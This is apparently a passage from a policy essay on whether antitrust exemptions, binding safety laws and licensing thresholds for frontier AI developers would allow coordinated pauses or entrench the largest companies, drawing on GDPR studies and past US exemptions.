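If a law ordered every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold, the companies would stop because they had to, and they wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, and legally he is right. A law could also bind a developer that had refused to join a voluntary pause, which an antitrust exemption can't do.

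He also thought in June that it was the least likely solution in the near term. There was some movement in mid-September, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But the same month, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators disagreed about how far safety legislation should go. Even if Congress passed a law, a regulator would probably need a year or more to write the thresholds.

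Lighter laws don't have the same effect. The Institute for Law & AI points out that neither California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, nor the draft of New York's RAISE Act required any particular safety measure. Both would have required developers to publish a plan and take reasonable care. Each developer could have done that alone, so neither law could have been used to defend a joint pause.

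The wording of a binding rule also determines how much it protects. Suppose the rule requires a 60-day halt after a failed test, and Adams, Baker and Clark agree to make it 90. The rule gives them a complete defense to an antitrust claim over the first 60 days, but they have no defense for the last 30 unless an exemption covers them. The Chamber's experts worried that Congress would write an exemption that technology soon made obsolete, and the same could easily happen to a threshold in a binding rule. A regulator that could update the rule quickly would reduce that problem.

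### European enforcement

None of the American routes binds the European Commission. In 1988, American pulp exporters argued before the EU's highest court that an American statute exempted their export association from antitrust law. The court replied that the statute allowed them to form a cartel but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both American and EU law. The July bill would have the same weakness, because it permits joint delays but does not require them. An American rule that required the conduct would give developers a better argument, because they would break American law by refusing.

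If Adams had worldwide sales of $40 billion, a pause that was legal in the United States could still bring a European fine of up to 10 percent of those sales, or $4 billion. Leaving Europe out of the pause would hardly help, because a model that hasn't been trained can't be sold there either.

European authorities can also permit cooperation. In April 2020 the Commission sent a "comfort letter" to an association of drug makers that wanted to coordinate production of scarce hospital medicines. Like a business review letter, it did not bind courts. An EU safety law would protect companies much better if it required a halt and left them no choice.

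Britain can act faster because the Competition Act 1998 lets ministers exclude agreements from the ban on anticompetitive deals for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did this in March 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate on stock and deliveries, and the order took effect within days of the announcement. Ministers could do the same for an AI pause, but the order would protect developers only from British competition law.

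## Would an exemption or safety regulation entrench the largest developers?

A broad exemption from antitrust law could entrench the largest AI developers, especially if Congress also passed rules that kept new developers out. Critics of the companies' safety proposals often combine two objections, that competitors would use an exemption to collude and that small developers could not afford to comply with licensing or testing rules. The cost objection is weaker against laws that spare small developers, as the first American laws on frontier AI mostly do.

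### Reactions to the waiver request

On September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei asked for a waiver, Ferguson gave the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. He said AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be deeply suspicious if they also wanted an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

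Two Republican senators were blunter at a hearing the same day, according to a Politico account reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, mocked AI executives for warning that they might destroy the world while trying to "lock in our monopoly status". If they believed the warning, he said, they should stop. Any one company could lawfully stop on its own, but companies that agreed to stop together would probably need the exemption he opposes. Josh Hawley said he would never agree to exempt three or four of the most powerful companies in history so that they could collude.

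In October the administration dismissed the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", Law360 reported. In business slang, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away from a company's customers.

The administration and the antimonopoly groups hold this position for opposite reasons. Officials who think the market works well don't want the government to spoil it. In March, White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch said that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now" and counted at least five frontier developers that kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Khan and AI Now think a few companies already have too much power and shouldn't get more.

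Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse, but they don't object to safety talks themselves. In their October article in *Washington Monthly*, they propose a way to structure the talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". AI Now has doubted industry-led safety for longer. In 2023 it warned that audits could entrench the technology industry's power and distract from structural remedies. But that same year it joined two other groups in proposing that companies be required to prove their systems are not harmful, so it wants stricter rules than the companies would choose.

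Karpf complains that Amodei consistently favors regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage by requiring testing and auditing that it already does. This is partly true, since a company that already pays for outside evaluators loses little when a law makes its rivals pay too. But a sincere company would also try a practice before recommending it, so the pattern is weak evidence of Amodei's motives.

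### Why an exemption and barriers to entry are worse together

Competitors can profit from an exemption without discussing prices. Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark, the three imaginary developers, each spend $20 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If they agree to train half as often, each saves about $10 billion, and customers who have no better alternative keep paying the same subscription. The agreement might also prevent a disaster, and an official couldn't tell from the companies' conduct whether they cared about safety, money or both.

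The savings would not last if a fourth developer, Davis, could train at full speed and take customers from Adams, Baker and Clark. A license that takes 18 months to obtain might hold Davis back and protect the three developers' profits. Without the exemption, the license would still keep Davis out, but the three would have to keep competing with each other. Ferguson is therefore right to be more suspicious of the two requests together than of either alone.

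Even together, an exemption and safety regulation might not protect a cartel for long. An American license would not stop Chinese developers from training models, and those developers are only months behind. Some supporters of legal protection also want much less than permission to collude. Lawfare has suggested safe harbors for safety collaboration that leave the core of antitrust law unchanged, and Amodei originally asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations.

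### What testing and licensing would cost

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has long accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. Kahn reports that Sacks called Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, and said China would not accept the same constraints.

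In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller argues that Anthropic can afford independent tests and a compliance department, but a ten-person start-up can't. He asks readers to imagine established drug companies designing the approval process for the cheaper generic drugs that compete with theirs.

Safety rules that apply to every developer can favor the largest ones. A $10 million set of tests would cost a developer with $20 billion in sales 0.05 percent of its revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $20 million in sales half its revenue. Delays can be just as harmful, because a start-up with enough cash for nine months may not survive a six-month review.

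Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He admits that chains probably find it easier to comply, but thinks the public is still better off with inspections. The comparison is imperfect, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. He makes a more useful comparison with the car industry, which he says is somewhat concentrated, but mainly for reasons other than regulation. The same is probably true of frontier AI, because a company that can pay $1 billion to train a model can usually pay $10 million to test it. Miller's objection is much stronger against rules that cover ordinary start-ups, including those that adapt somebody else's model.

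### Size thresholds

Legislators can answer much of this objection by leaving small developers out. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, 130 times that threshold.

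New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act uses California's revenue threshold instead.

Amodei pointed to such thresholds in August 2026 when he wrote that SB 53 completely exempts smaller companies, which is a slight overstatement. A developer with less revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. But only the larger developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

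Each kind of threshold has a weakness. Revenue is a poor measure of danger because investors can pay for a powerful model before its developer sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up run by one of OpenAI's founders, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product. A computing threshold would cover a company like that, but it covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. To deal with this, California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

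Thresholds can also discourage growth. Many French companies stop at 49 employees because a long list of legal duties begins at 50. An AI developer is less likely to turn away customers to stay below $500 million, since a successful one can pass that figure within months. But it might sell itself to a larger company instead of building a compliance department, which would add to concentration.

### Slowing only the leaders

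In the August post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of the July open letter's pacing proposal would slow the very best models without constraining developers who are catching up. He argued that this would hurt the leading companies and help challengers, including those that release open weights.

Suppose Davis is six months behind Adams, and a rule halves Adams's pace. After a year Adams has made only six months of progress, and Davis has caught up. So far Amodei is right, but Davis is now at the frontier, and the rule slows it too. Davis can't pull ahead of Adams, even if its researchers have found a much better method. Customers would get more suppliers of similar models, which should lower prices, but no newcomer could overtake the leaders as the leaders overtook earlier companies.

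Slower progress also probably would not hurt the leading companies' business. In Gan's model, the companies do better as a group under a common rule, partly because they stop spending money just to beat each other. A leader could lose some of its advantage under such a rule and still become more profitable.

The rule could be worse for safety than a limit on every developer. If Davis catches up by skimping on precautions, two developers will have dangerous models instead of one. Safety tests for every developer near the frontier would reduce that risk but would also make it harder to catch up.

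### Concentration after Europe's data-protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has given economists a good chance to study how new rules affect small companies. It restricts how businesses use personal data, and most of it applies to businesses of every size.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, so concentration among suppliers, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained most of the extra share. The overall increase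 had disappeared by the end of 2018, but some of it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a similar pattern on more than 110,000 websites, which they followed from a year before the law to six months after it. Every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share.

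The losses were larger among apps. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of the apps to the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half. The drop in new apps may matter more than the disappearances, since nobody can predict which new app will become popular.

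These studies show that a rule meant to restrain large technology companies can help them, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about SB 53, because a law with a $500 million threshold imposes no comparable cost on a ten-person company. But the websites' behavior suggests that customers may favor large suppliers even when a threshold exempts small ones. Many websites probably kept Google because a famous supplier seemed safer when the rules were new, and a hospital could reason the same way about AI. If Adams has passed a government test and a small developer is exempt from it, the hospital may choose Adams, and the small developer will have lost a customer because of the exemption. A cheap voluntary version of the test would help small developers compete.

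### What happened to earlier exemptions

American antitrust law has long disfavored exemptions, as one of the Chamber of Commerce's experts pointed out, but Congress has granted quite a few. The one for insurance began as a temporary measure. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act covered insurance, in a prosecution of nearly 200 fire insurers for fixing premiums in six southern states. The next year Congress suspended the Sherman Act for insurers until 1948 so that states could write their own rules. After that, insurers kept their immunity wherever a state regulated them, except for boycotts. Congress did not end the immunity for health insurers until January 2021, and other insurers still have it.

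It is less clear that the exemption did much harm. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2009 that ending it for health insurers would have no significant effect on premiums, because state laws already banned much of the same conduct. The 2021 law left insurers free to pool records of past claims. Small insurers need these records most, because they have too few customers of their own to estimate risks accurately. Shared records of AI incidents could help small developers in the same way, if they had access.

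Ocean shipping is a closer parallel to a slowdown, because shipping lines coordinated both prices and capacity. From 1916 they could fix cargo rates together if a federal board approved. A 1984 law let their agreements take effect 45 days after filing unless the regulator persuaded a court to stop them. The 2026 bill would similarly leave the government to seek an injunction. Congress later weakened the price-fixing groups, called conferences, without repealing the exemption. They lost most of their power after a 1998 law let each member sign confidential contracts with its own customers, which protected its freedom to make a better offer.

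Shipping companies still share vessels under the exemption. When freight prices soared during the pandemic, critics blamed the companies' alliances, but the Federal Maritime Commission concluded in 2022 that surging demand and congested ports were responsible. Congress strengthened the commission that year and left the exemption in place.

The exemption that ended best, which covered university financial aid, had an expiry date. After the antitrust case against the Ivy League universities and MIT, Congress let universities agree on common methods for measuring financial need if they admitted students without considering that need. Congress renewed the exemption several times. In January 2022, former students sued 16 universities, arguing that some of them had favored wealthy applicants and therefore never qualified for it. Congress let the exemption expire that September, and universities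 have since agreed to pay more than $300 million in settlements, while denying wrongdoing.

### Observers, expiry dates and access for outsiders

An exemption for AI safety could borrow from these cases by including an expiry date. Companies would then have to persuade Congress to renew it, whereas critics of the insurance exemption had to spend decades persuading Congress to repeal it. With a three-year limit in the 2026 bill, companies could use the exemption now but would have to show results to keep it. However, an exemption with an expiry date might lapse by accident during an emergency.

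Government observers are a second safeguard, but they have to care about competition. The Securities and Exchange Commission began supervising the New York Stock Exchange in 1934 and had the power to change the fixed commissions its members charged, but it allowed them until 1975. An AI safety agency might similarly tolerate a slowdown that kept its industry calm and profitable. Congress provided better oversight in a 1975 law that lets American oil companies plan for supply emergencies with the International Energy Agency while the Justice Department and the FTC monitor the work. AI developers could hold their safety talks on similar terms, with one official who understands models and another who watches for signs of a cartel.

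Outsiders also need access to what the members learn, a concern Singh raised in ProMarket about Project Glasswing. Congress could make an exemption conditional on sharing safety information with any developer that protects it properly. That would keep members from withholding the information to hurt competitors, without making it harder to warn those competitors about a dangerous flaw.

### Where the camps agree, and where they don't

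Many people on both sides prefer binding public rules to private agreements. Khan dismissed the companies' White House accord in October, saying self-regulation by big technology companies had failed and that "Congress needs to legislate", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also argues against relying on the industry. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general wants Congress to pass safety and transparency rules that don't shield the leading companies from competition, according to Chen's *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (2026).

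Hawley belongs to this group, although he firmly rejected the exemption. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he called for new AI regulation two weeks later and promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Liability appeals to people who worry about entrenchment because a small developer pays little if its model causes no harm. But it does much less to deter a start-up with $20 million from risking a $1 billion disaster, because the start-up could never pay the damages. Requiring insurance would help, but it would bring back some of the cost of entering the market.

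Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, goes further, proposing independent tests for models above a computing threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that failed, subject to protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections matter to small developers as well as large ones, because a president who controls the regulator could delay one company's model and approve its rival's.

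Licensing divides the critics of an exemption. Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 that an independent body should license advanced AI developers, while Sacks opposes even a milder approval process. Khan compares AI to pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, which both need government approval, but she has not said that AI models should need it too. As a middle ground, Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* supports antitrust investigations of AI companies and suggests a safety body modeled on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the power grid with the industry's help. Those standards become binding only when a federal commission approves them. Amodei has said he supports a similar idea from Hassabis, based on the securities industry's self-regulator. The stock exchange's history is a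 reason to give antitrust enforcers a role in any such body.

Open-weight models are harder to compromise on. Nobody can withdraw weights after a release, so even a rule that treated all models alike would be much stricter for open ones, whose developers would have only one chance to get it right. Miller expects such rules to push businesses toward paying companies like Anthropic for access. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open weights, and he supports testing them when they are near the frontier. But he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still disagreed about open models in December, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

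A regulator could narrow the dispute by considering only the danger a new open model would add to that of models people can already download. Most open models would pass easily because similar ones are already public. The few that failed would be the most capable, which Khan and other defenders of open weights most want as competition for the leading developers.
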